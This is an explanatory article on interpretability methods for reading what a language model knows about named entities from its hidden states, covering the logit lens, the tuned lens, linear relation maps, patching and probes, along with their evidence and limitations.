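# Reading what a language model knows about an entity from its hidden states: vocabulary projection, patching and self-description

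## What does it mean to read an entity's attribute from a hidden state?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes many intermediate vectors (lists of numbers). Interpretability researchers study how such networks produce their outputs, and they try to find out what information these vectors carry. Names are a convenient test case. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model will often continue with "trumpet". The prompt doesn't mention a trumpet, so the fact has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Facts stored in the weights are called parametric knowledge. During the computation, the fact must pass from the weights into the vectors. Reading an attribute from a hidden state means taking one of these vectors, usually one at the name, and recovering "trumpet" from it by some method other than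 letting the model finish the sentence.

### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), two open models used in much of the early work, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Less common names are split into several tokens; for example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs.

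These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as a sum, leaving out normalisation steps:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

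The hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The residual stream is the running total that each position accumulates from layer to layer.

The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the attention sublayer, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of vectors derived from the states there, so information flows only from left to right. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention can carry information from "Miles" to "Davis". Evidence from Geva and colleagues suggests that what the model has learned about the man is then added mostly by the MLP sublayers in the early layers.

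After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a score for each token, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If "trumpet" scores highest, the model's prediction is "trumpet".

### Facts as triples, and the last token of the name

Researchers write a fact about an entity as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Miles Davis, plays, trumpet). This example comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which, like several other papers, calls the attribute the "object". A prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the" gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute.

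Most work on reading attributes looks at the hidden state at the last token of the name, called the subject state, mainly because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The state at "Miles" is the same whatever surname follows. Of the name's tokens, only the last can draw on the whole name. For the same reason, the words "plays the" cannot affect the subject state in "Miles Davis plays the", so if that state contains the trumpet, it does so alongside whatever else the model has retrieved about Davis, such as his birthplace.

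Geva and colleagues tested the importance of the name more directly. For each of GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly and blocked the final position from attending to the name in a few neighbouring layers. When these were middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%, so the model uses information from the name fairly late in its computation. But the blocking removes everything the name positions carry, so it cannot show that one particular attribute was passed to the final position this way.

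### Three kinds of readout, and the probe

A readout is any procedure that turns a hidden state into words, scores or labels. The simplest kind, vocabulary projection, takes a single hidden state from an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final hidden state, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The basic form, the logit lens, needs no training. Later variants apply a fitted correction before the multiplication.

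Patching uses a hidden state and a second prompt, the inspection prompt, which contains a placeholder, such as X in "The capital of X is". The researcher runs the model on this prompt, replaces the state at X with the state under inspection, and lets the model continue. The output is either generated text or next-token probabilities. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) gave this procedure its general form in *Patchscopes*. The procedure requires no training when the decoding model, which produces the words, is a copy of the inspected model. Otherwise, the researcher generally has to fit a mapping from the inspected model's vectors to the decoding model's vectors.

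Methods in the third family take one or more hidden states and a question or request in plain language, and produce a free-text description. Some are hard to distinguish from patching. SelfIE, for instance, inserts the state of a single token and needs no training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), by contrast, inserts the states of every token in the input at one layer, and its decoding model must be fine-tuned on question-and-answer data even when it starts as a copy of the inspected model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared LIT with Patchscopes and found that the output often reflected the decoding model's own knowledge rather than the inspected model's. Projection is much less prone to this because it ends in one matrix multiplication.

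The older alternative is the probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on labelled hidden states. To read a musician's instrument, a researcher would run several hundred musicians' names through the model, save the subject state for each, label it with the right instrument, fit a classifier (often a linear one) on most of the pairs, and test it on the rest. The classifier outputs one label from a list fixed in advance, so if the list has only "trumpet", "piano" and "guitar", it cannot output "tuba".

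High accuracy on the test set can mislead. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a probe can succeed by memorising its training data. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on the same words with random labels, which it can get right only by memorising. They subtracted its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones and called the difference selectivity. Linear probes tended to be more selective than complex ones, which is one of the main reasons for keeping probes simple.

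### Four claims about one trumpet

Suppose some readout returns "trumpet" for the Miles Davis state. At least four different claims might follow, and papers often slide from one to the next:

1. The attribute is encoded in the state.
2. This method can decode it.
3. The model uses it to produce its output.
4. The model can state it when asked.

Encoding is the hardest of these to define. Belinkov reviews an account on which training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information $I(z;h)$ between a property $z$ and a hidden state $h$, or how much the state reduces one's uncertainty about the property. Mutual information alone is too weak a criterion. If the state identifies a musician's name, and each name goes with one instrument, then the state determines the instrument even in a model that has never learned anything about jazz, because one could look up the name in an encyclopaedia.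 A useful definition of encoding therefore has to restrict the function that extracts the property. The function should be simple, and after being fitted on some musicians it should work on others.

Whether an attribute can be read from a hidden state always depends on the method, so a failed reading is only weak evidence that the attribute is absent. Hernandez and colleagues tried several linear ways of getting from a company's hidden state to its chief executive. None reproduced GPT-J's own answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies when prompted. The company's hidden state may hold the name in a form that no linear map can extract, or the model may assemble the name over several layers. With patching, a successful reading is also ambiguous because, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the computation after the patch can add information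 that the state did not contain.

Testing whether a model uses an attribute requires changing the hidden state and seeing how the output changes, because even an accurate readout can't establish cause. Hernandez and colleagues calculated how GPT-J's hidden state for Miles Davis would have to change for the model to treat him as a guitarist, using Cat Stevens as the example of a guitarist. When they substituted the altered state, GPT-J's continuation of "Miles Davis plays the" changed from "trumpet in his band" to "guitar live with his band". A property that a probe can read may or may not be one that the model relies on, and Belinkov reviews experiments that point each way. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties that probes could read easily from a language model's hidden states, and the model's predictions did not always get much worse. In an earlier experiment, Giulianelli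 and colleagues used a probe to adjust the hidden states, and the model then did better on examples that test agreement between subject and verb.

The last claim is about behaviour, and we can test it by asking the model. The result depends on how the prompt is worded and what else it contains.

### England, London and Oslo

A hidden state can encode the correct attribute even when the model outputs a wrong one. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that led GPT-J to output falsehoods it would not otherwise have produced. One prompt states twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and then begins the sentence a third time, which GPT-J completes with "Oslo". The researchers then took the hidden state at the last mention of "England", applied a linear map they had estimated from eight examples of the capital-city relation, and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix. "London"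 was typically among the top three tokens.

They ran 11,891 prompts of this kind, over many relations. GPT-J's first choice was the true answer in 2% of them. The readout's first choice was the true answer in 54%, and its top three included the true answer in 71%. A second set of prompts stated the falsehood once and then gave an instruction to repeat it exactly. In that set, the true answer was GPT-J's first choice in 3% of prompts and the readout's in 63%.

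The researchers' best evidence that the linear map does not supply London by itself is a separate comparison on ordinary prompts. The same kind of map did far worse at predicting GPT-J's answers from the bare token embedding, before any layer had added to it, than from the subject state. The word "England" is therefore not enough until the layers have processed it. It was reasonable to check this because the researchers derived the map from GPT-J's own computation, even though eight examples cannot cover thousands of subjects.

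The example separates encoding a fact from stating it *in a given prompt*. GPT-J could name London when the prompt wasn't misleading. It would be a much stronger result if a readout found a fact that the model never states under any prompt, but these prompts could not produce that result because they start from facts the model gets right.

### Two sources of test facts

The relation dataset that Hernandez and colleagues assembled for this work has become a standard test for readouts. It contains 47 relations and just over 11,000 subject–attribute pairs. The 26 factual relations make up 9,696 of the pairs, and the rest cover commonsense (374), linguistic knowledge such as past tenses (806) and social bias (213). Each relation has a prompt template, such as "[subject] plays the". A typical entry is (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba), one of 513 for that relation.

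The dataset's relations differ greatly in size. The country-to-currency relation has only 30 pairs, so one more correct answer raises its score by more than three percentage points. Researchers also usually keep only the facts that the inspected model completes correctly, which for GPT-J meant 4,652 of the 9,696 factual pairs. A high score on this filtered set therefore doesn't show whether a readout can recover facts that the model encodes but fails to output, only that it recovers facts the model can output.

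PopQA covers more obscure entities. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built it by sampling triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and turning each into a question with a hand-written template for its relation. For example, the triple (Zijah Sokolović, place of birth, Sarajevo) becomes "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" The dataset has about 14,000 questions over 16 relations, all in English. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PopQA*, each record also lists acceptable answers and the monthly Wikipedia page views of both subject and attribute.

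The page views are a proxy for how often people write about an entity, and therefore for how likely a model is to have learned about it. In 2022, the strongest model that Mallen and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered only 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions. PopQA is therefore a source of facts that a model may well not have learned. The relation dataset contains few such facts because its subjects are famous.

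Its scores can also overstate what a model has memorised, because names give clues to nationality and a few answers dominate some relations. The models often output "red" for questions about colour. Accuracy was high on questions about which country a place is in and was unrelated to popularity, which the researchers took as a sign of guessing from surface clues. A decoding model given only the name can make the same guesses.

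## What does projecting an entity's state into the vocabulary show?

Before it multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the unembedding matrix, the logit lens applies the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

A token's score is the dot product of its row of $W_U$ with the normalised state.

### Why an intermediate state is readable at all

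The method comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who projected GPT-2's states as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", some intermediate layers gave "million", and the final prediction was a comma (the right word was "billion"). After "an aut", an intermediate layer gave "oreceptor", and the final prediction was "oregressive". Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense, but later layers produced words of roughly the right kind, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

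Intermediate states need not make sense when multiplied by $W_U$. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, which would make the intermediate projections meaningless without changing the model's outputs. Residual connections make such a model unlikely. Because layers only add to the state, a direction that raises the score of "trumpet" at layer 20 will still do so at layer 48 unless a layer in between cancels it. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, may also help by favouring many small changes over a few big ones. According to nostalgebraist, this explanation is plausible but doesn't account for why the state at a token in GPT-2 mostly stops resembling that token after the first layer, when one would expect the resemblance to last for several.

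### A vocabulary of four words

In this example, which uses invented numbers, hidden states have three components, the vocabulary has four tokens, and there is no normalisation. The state for Miles Davis is $h = (2, 1, -1)$.

| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| jazz | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.66 |
| trumpet | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| guitar | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.09 |
| banana | (−1, 0, 1) | −3 | 0.002 |

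"Jazz" ranks above "trumpet" in the projection of Davis's hidden state. This isn't a mistake, because the calculation doesn't specify a relation, such as which instrument he played. The projection is the same whether the prompt continues with "plays the" or "was born in". Someone looking for the instrument must already know that, of the two words, only "trumpet" names one.

We also can't read 0.24 as the model's confidence that Davis played the trumpet, because deleting "jazz" from the vocabulary would raise the figure to 0.73 without changing $h$.

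### Counting attributes in the top fifty

Projections of real names can look impressive. At layer 22 of GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" among the top tokens for Joe Montana, and "piano", "composition" and "violin" for the composer Ferruccio Busoni. To provide a measurement as well as examples, they had to decide in advance what would count as an attribute of each subject.

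For every subject they retrieved 100 paragraphs from English Wikipedia with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking algorithm. They kept a paragraph only if the exact name appeared in it or in its title, so that text about the 2004 Summer Olympics wouldn't count for the 2020 Games. That left about 58 paragraphs per subject in the GPT-2 sample. They split these into tokens and threw out duplicates, common words and anything shorter than three characters. The result was a candidate set $A_s$ of about 1,150 tokens for each subject $s$. The attributes rate is the share of the projection's top 50 tokens, $T_{50}(h)$, that belong to this set:

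$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50}(h) \cap A_s|}{50}$$

At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers of both GPT-2 and GPT-J to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher there than at the first token of the name, the token just after the name, or the end of the prompt. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) later applied the metric to keywords to evaluate models' knowledge of specialist fields.

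The candidates make up about 2% of the vocabulary, so tokens drawn at random would score about 2%, compared with the 50% observed. That baseline is easy to beat, because the candidates are mostly ordinary English words and much of the vocabulary is fragments. The researchers' comparison with the input embeddings is more informative. They projected the embedding of each token in a name, before any layer had acted on it, and took the best rate among them, which averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. When they first averaged a name's embeddings into one vector, the rates were 4.1% and 11.5%. A fair part of the final score may therefore come from associations of the word pieces themselves, such as "iPod" with music players, and the rest from the layers.

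### Which sublayers add the attributes

To find the source of the added attributes in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues set the updates from ten consecutive MLP sublayers to zero at the last token of the name and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Cancelling the early MLP sublayers cut the rate by about 88% on average, whereas cancelling attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. They used the term subject enrichment for the process in which the early layers, mainly through their MLP sublayers, add associations to the last token of the name before the model has processed any relation that follows. One large component of the MLP update for Leonard Bernstein at layer 4 projected to words such as "violin", "opera" and "composer". They found such cases by manual inspection and did not measure how common they were.

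Zeroing ten layers of updates removes the associations along with everything else those sublayers contribute, possibly including whatever makes the state interpretable when projected with $W_U$. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, faced this problem while studying why irrelevant text makes models less accurate. Cancelling the MLP updates at the subject lowered the correct answer's score, but they declined to attribute the whole effect to the associations in those updates.

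Their test of enrichment itself, which involves no deletion, measures whether the MLP updates at a subject support that subject's attributes more than another subject's attributes. The updates did so across a group of five models that included Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and placing an irrelevant sentence before the prompt left the effect practically unchanged. MLP updates at words in the irrelevant sentence, such as "Computers", also favoured words associated with them. By contrast, Kukreja and colleagues detected no comparable factual enrichment at "Mary" and "John" in sentences about who gave a drink to whom. Enrichment therefore seems to happen at any word with strong associations, not only at encyclopaedic entities.

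MLP sublayers may not dominate in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the older experiments on newer model families, using 100 correctly completed facts per model. The results for GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B matched the earlier account. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention sublayers contributed more than MLP sublayers.

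The evidence for Qwen is somewhat inconsistent. When the researchers corrupted the name with noise, restoring the original early attention outputs brought back much of the correct answer's probability. Yet corrupting only those outputs again did little harm. The two kinds of evidence agreed only when the researchers zeroed attention outputs over five consecutive layers. They concluded that the milder intervention had failed to suppress attention properly. Qwen may instead have several routes to the same fact and be able to do without one of them. The result from Kukreja and colleagues does not settle this, because they measured what the MLP updates contain, not how much attention contributes alongside them. Under either explanation, the attributes end up at the last token of the name, which is where a readout would be taken.

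### How the attribute gets from the name to the answer

Geva and colleagues proposed that recall takes three steps. First, early layers add information about the entity to the state at the last token of its name. Second, information about the relation moves to the final position of the prompt. Third, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the entity's state.

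To test the last step, extraction, they projected each attention update at the final position and checked whether its top token matched the model's answer. It did in at least one layer for 68% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31% for MLP updates. When they gave the attention sublayers subject states from early layers instead of the enriched ones, extraction fell by as much as half.

In the projection of the subject state at the layers where extraction took place, the answer's average rank was 999.5. That is within the top 2% of a vocabulary of 50,000, but far below the top fifty. A few very poor ranks could be skewing the average, and the median might be better. Still, the average is a reason not to take an attributes rate of 50% as a sign that half of a model's facts can be read from the top of the list. The state contains many associations, but the one that answers a given question is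 usually further down.

A projection of the subject state could miss a fact that the model reliably recalls, because some of the fact may be in the weights of attention heads instead. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's weights mapped a token of the subject's name to the answer. One head, for example, mapped "iPod" to "Apple". In such cases, the subject state only needs to identify the subject, and the head can supply the attribute.

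### Adding up contributions from the name and the relation

A less sequential picture comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*. Their method, direct logit attribution, applies the unembedding matrix to the separate pieces of a hidden state. Since the state is a sum of contributions $c_j$ from attention heads and MLP sublayers, the score of token $t$ is a sum as well, if one treats the normalisation as a fixed scaling:

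$$w_t \cdot h = \sum_j w_t \cdot c_j$$

Here $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$. The researchers split each head's contribution further by the prompt words it read from. They did this mainly for Pythia-2.8b, on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations.

Some attention heads read almost entirely from the subject. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, such a head still raises the score of "basketball". Others read almost entirely from the relation and raise the scores of a whole category, such as sports or countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP sublayers at the final position also raise the whole category without favouring the correct member. Over the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP sublayers 30%. These figures exclude several components that lowered the score.

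In the invented example, suppose that attention copies the Davis vector unchanged to the final position, and that the words "plays the" add $(2, -2, 0)$. The sum is $(4, -1, -1)$, which gives "trumpet" 4, "jazz" 3 and "guitar" 2. Adding the relation "plays the" has moved the instrument above the genre, although the Davis vector is the same.

A projection taken at the end of a prompt can reflect the prompt's wording as well as the entity. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", Pythia-2.8b ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Paris" ranks high because of the tower, but "Belgium" probably does mostly because a country name fits the prompt, so its rank is poor evidence that the model associates the tower with Belgium. Projecting the subject state avoids this problem, but then nothing distinguishes the country from other words associated with the tower.

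The boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge, and the pattern changes with model size. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, heads that read only from the relation often did favour the correct answer, apparently because information about the subject had already moved onto the relation's words. When the researchers blocked attention from those words to the subject, the preference disappeared.

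### Questions with several answers

"List three cities in France" has many correct answers, and the model must avoid repeating itself. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied prompts like this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using a variant of the logit lens that they call Token Lens. It isolates what the final position takes from a chosen set of words $S$, such as the name of the country. For head $i$ in layer $\ell$, let $p_j^{\ell,i}$ be the attention weight from the final position to token $j$, and $v_j^{\ell,i}$ the vector that the head reads there. Token Lens computes

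$$a_S^{\ell} = W_O^{\ell}\;\mathrm{concat}_i\Big(\sum_{j \in S} p_j^{\ell,i}\, v_j^{\ell,i}\Big)$$

where $W_O^{\ell}$ is the layer's output matrix, and then normalises and unembeds the result. An ordinary projection of the final position would mix the country's contribution with everything else in the prompt.

Yan and Jia analysed only the cases in which all three of a model's answers were right, which were about 70% of countries but only 9–14% of the musicians and actors they asked about. In the middle layers, attention to the subject mainly raised the score of the subject's own name, and raised the answers' scores much less. MLP sublayers at the final position then raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already given. From around layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered the scores of those answers, and the MLP sublayers reinforced the effect.

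This result fits poorly with the three-step account, in which attention heads take an attribute out of an enriched subject state. Here, attention seems mostly to carry the subject's identity forward, and later MLP sublayers seem to produce the answers from it. If that is right, the subject state may hold less of the answer than the attributes rate suggests. The two accounts partly agree, since attention did noticeably promote answers for countries and their cities, though much less for songs and films. Part of the difference may come from scoring only the first token of each answer. "Shape" doesn't identify the song "Shape of You" well, and a projection could easily miss a song that the model represents as a unit. Yan and Jia caution that they cannot cleanly separate the point where the model recalls an answer from the points where it merely amplifies one already present.

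### Where the projection goes wrong

The projection is least reliable at early layers. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that these layers gave guesses such as "Garland", with no evident link to the text. For names, the projection can stay uninformative until later layers. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, Geva and colleagues got "Jr", "Sr" and "era" from GPT-2's layer 25, and "Hockey" and "NHL" had appeared by layer 35. The projection can't show whether the model hadn't yet retrieved Messier's sport by layer 25 or had retrieved it in a form that $W_U$ doesn't fit.

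The attributes rate could also rise partly because states become easier to read in later layers. Geva and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate starts low at the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate. Their argument seems fair for the last few layers, but it gives little evidence about when enrichment begins. Later methods apply a learned or averaged correction before projecting, partly because projection accuracy varies across layers.

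The projection is also skewed towards likely next tokens, because training adjusts the state at every position, including the end of a name, to help predict what comes next. GPT-2's projection for "Iron Man" contains "3" and "2", presumably from the film sequels, along with "Marvel" and "Stark". "Jr" and "Sr" are still among Messier's top tokens at layer 40. Such tokens are evidence of how text tends to continue after a name, which only sometimes overlaps with facts about the entity.

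Projection always produces a list of single tokens, so Geva and colleagues had to accept "Wash" as the answer when a model was about to write "Washington". Chughtai and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing facts whose first token nearly identifies the answer, such as sports and countries. Titles are harder because the first token of "The Devil Wears Prada" is "The", which doesn't identify the film. No single token can express that someone left a band in a particular year. In multilingual models, the tokens may also be in English when the prompt is in another language.

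Finally, the attributes rate counts words merely associated with an entity as its attributes. GPT-2's projection for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". "Bangkok" would count as a hit if a single retrieved paragraph mentioned a visit there. Messier's projection includes three teams he played for, the Oilers, Rangers and Canucks, and two he didn't, the Islanders and Leafs. An article on his career could easily mention all five. Choe and colleagues loosened the criterion further by counting a token as correct if a separate language model rates it as similar enough in meaning to any candidate. This accepts valid synonyms but may also accept more words that are merely associated with the entity.

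A stricter test would score each subject's projection against other subjects' candidate lists. If Messier's top fifty matched the list for Brett Hull, another hockey player, almost as well as his own, the rate would mostly reflect that Messier is a hockey player, and little else about him. The comparison by Kukreja and colleagues is a step toward this test, but it covers MLP updates and not the complete hidden state. How much such a comparison proves also depends on which other subject is used, because Messier is far easier to tell from Germany than from Hull.

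## Can a corrected projection read earlier layers and particular relations?

The logit lens treats every layer as if it were the last, and it has no way of taking a relation into account. One remedy for both problems is to transform the hidden state before projecting it, using a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ (together, an affine map):

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A h + b)\big)$$

If $A$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero, this is the logit lens. The main corrections differ in where $A$ and $b$ come from.

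| Readout | $A$ | $b$ | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | 0 | none |
| Tuned lens | trained matrix | trained vector | the model's final output on ordinary text |
| Relation map | scaled average of derivatives | average offset | eight examples of one relation |
| Jacobian lens | average of derivatives | 0 | about a thousand ordinary passages |

In the four-word example, the state $h = (2, 1, -1)$ put "jazz" ahead of "trumpet". Suppose the map for "plays the instrument" is $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, -1, 1)$ with $b = 0$. It reverses the sign of the second component, turning $h$ into $(2, -1, -1)$. "Trumpet" now scores 2, "jazz" and "guitar" score 1 each, and "banana" scores −3, so "trumpet" comes first with a probability of about 0.57.

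If $A$ is all zeros and $b = (2, -1, -1)$, the map gives the same output for Davis as before, but it also gives that output for every other subject. A second musician distinguishes the two maps. If a guitarist's state is $(-2, 1, -4)$, the first map ranks "guitar" first, at 0.53, while the second still gives "trumpet". A correct reading for one subject therefore doesn't show that the attribute came from the hidden state, since the fitted map could have supplied it.

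### Training the map on the model's own output

The tuned lens comes from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Their starting point is that the final hidden state equals the intermediate one plus the updates from all later layers, so the model's real output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{\ell} + \textstyle\sum_{k>\ell} u^{k}\big)\Big)$$

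where $u^k$ is the update from layer $k$. The logit lens sets the sum to zero. If the later updates are far from zero on average, the final normalisation then receives a vector unlike any it normally gets. A trained $b$ can make up for the average update. A trained $A$ deals with a separate problem, which is that the same information may lie along different directions at different layers.

These problems are serious in some models. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probability for each vocabulary token over a large body of text and compared it with the model's own average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.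 In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token, so projecting the state at "Davis" in such a model would mostly return "Davis".

The tuned lens has one pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ for each layer, trained with the model frozen to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output on ordinary text. Training started from the identity map and ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, which took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The lens's predictions were much less biased than the logit lens's and fitted the text better at every depth. The lens needs training but no labelled facts, and one trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

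Belrose and colleagues argue that using the model's output as the training target removes the incentive to learn anything the model doesn't know. That seems right, since the lens has no factual labels to memorise. But the output is a prediction of the next token, which at the end of a name is usually a comma, a verb or another part of the name. A perfect tuned lens would rank those above "trumpet", so low error on next-token prediction is weak evidence that a lens can read attributes from a subject state.

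The lens is better suited to the end of a prompt, where the attribute is the next token. There it can show answers that the final output lacks. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens on prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers and found that predictions from earlier layers were often less affected by those examples than the final output was. Belrose and colleagues extended this to BLOOM and GPT-Neo models. On a task about how two sentences relate in meaning, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final one.

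They also checked whether the lens depends on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed those directions inside the model. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on patterns the model doesn't use, but the test measured effects on next-token predictions in general text, which needn't involve facts about entities.

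### A separate map for each relation

Hernandez and colleagues brought the relation into the map. In a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", everything the model computes between the subject state $s$ and the final hidden state at the end of the prompt can be treated as one function, $F(s)$. Its Jacobian, $\partial F/\partial s$, is a matrix of slopes. Each entry gives how much one component of the output changes when one component of $s$ changes slightly. Near a particular subject $s_0$, the function is approximately linear:

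$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}(s - s_0)$$

To get a map for the whole relation, they averaged over eight subjects:

$$W_r = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i}\right], \qquad b_r = \mathbb{E}_i\left[F(s_i) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\Big|_{s_i} s_i\right]$$

For each of the eight, the prompt also contained the other seven as worked examples, so that the model would name an instrument. The final map is $\beta W_r s + b_r$. The averaged slopes were too shallow, which the researchers attribute to the normalisation steps, so the constant $\beta$, set at 2.25 for GPT-J, scales them up.

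The projection depends on the relation only through the prompts used to compute the slopes. For example, the same hidden state for Miles Davis would go through one matrix to read his instrument and another to read his birthplace.

A map is faithful for a subject if its top token matches the model's own answer. In GPT-J, 48% of the 47 relations had a map that was faithful for most subjects, averaged over 24 random draws of the eight examples. Simpler maps did worse, including the logit lens, a map that only added an average vector to the state, and an ordinary linear regression fitted to the same number of examples. The regression learned only from eight input-output pairs. Eight examples are probably enough for the Jacobian method because each Jacobian also shows how the model would respond to small changes in every direction.

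The maps failed most often on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers to be encoded linearly at a single layer. Relations with few possible answers are also easier to guess, but the maps did consistently better than random guessing.

The relation map is training-free in the sense that it uses no gradient descent, and Hernandez and colleagues present the lack of a training process as an advantage over probing. It does not meet the stricter standard of having no parameters fitted for the task, because someone must supply eight correct facts for each relation, and the researchers also searched for each relation's best layer. This makes it closer to a probe that needs very little data.

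The offset $b_r$ is one possible source of the answer, because it makes typical answers to the relation more likely whatever the subject is. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) dropped the offset and multiplied by the average Jacobian alone. In GPT-J and Llama-7b, this worked nearly as well for some relations, notably those between forms of a word, so the offset contributes little to them. The same may not hold for instruments or capitals.

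It is harder to rule out that the matrix $W_r$ supplies the fact. It summarises the layers between the subject state and the answer, and their weights may contain facts, such as the link from "iPod" to "Apple" made by one attention head. $W_r$ could therefore map a state that only identifies Miles Davis to "trumpet". The poor results from bare token embeddings are only partial evidence against this, because the embedding of the name's last token represents "Davis", which could be anyone called Davis. A stronger control would start from a state that identifies the person but does not yet contain his instrument, and it isn't obvious how to find one. The fact comes from GPT-J in either case, but it is unclear whether it was already in the hidden state or still in the weights of later layers.

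### Earlier layers, and the model's second choice

The relation map can work from early layers. For the sport that an athlete plays, it was faithful from about layer 7 of GPT-J's 28 layers until layer 17, after which its accuracy fell sharply. When Hernandez and colleagues removed the words of the relation from the prompt, so that the sport came directly after the name, as in "LeBron James basketball", accuracy kept improving in the later layers. They suggest that late layers discard information about the entity in favour of whatever helps predict the next token. In the shortened prompt, the next token is the sport, so the information that helps predict it is also information about the athlete.

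This contrasts oddly with the attributes rate, which keeps rising in late layers. The difference may arise because words associated with a person are often plausible continuations of a text, so a late state can contain many of them even after the model has lost the structure that the relation map needs.

Hernandez and colleagues apply a relation map and then the unembedding matrix to a hidden state, a readout they call the Attribute Lens. They applied it to every hidden state as GPT-J read "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was a basketball player who studied at Princeton and later became a senator. From the same hidden states, the map for sports produced strong candidates for his sport, and the map for universities did so for his university.

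This is the readout that recovered "London" after GPT-J had been misled into answering "Oslo". On prompts of that kind, its top three tokens included the true answer 71% of the time. That rate is less striking given that GPT-J's own top three included the answer in 41% of these prompts, and its top two in 33%. In a fair share of cases, then, the fact already ranked near the top of the model's ordinary output. The gap was wider for prompts with an instruction to repeat the falsehood, where the lens's top three included the true answer 78% of the time and the model's 25%.

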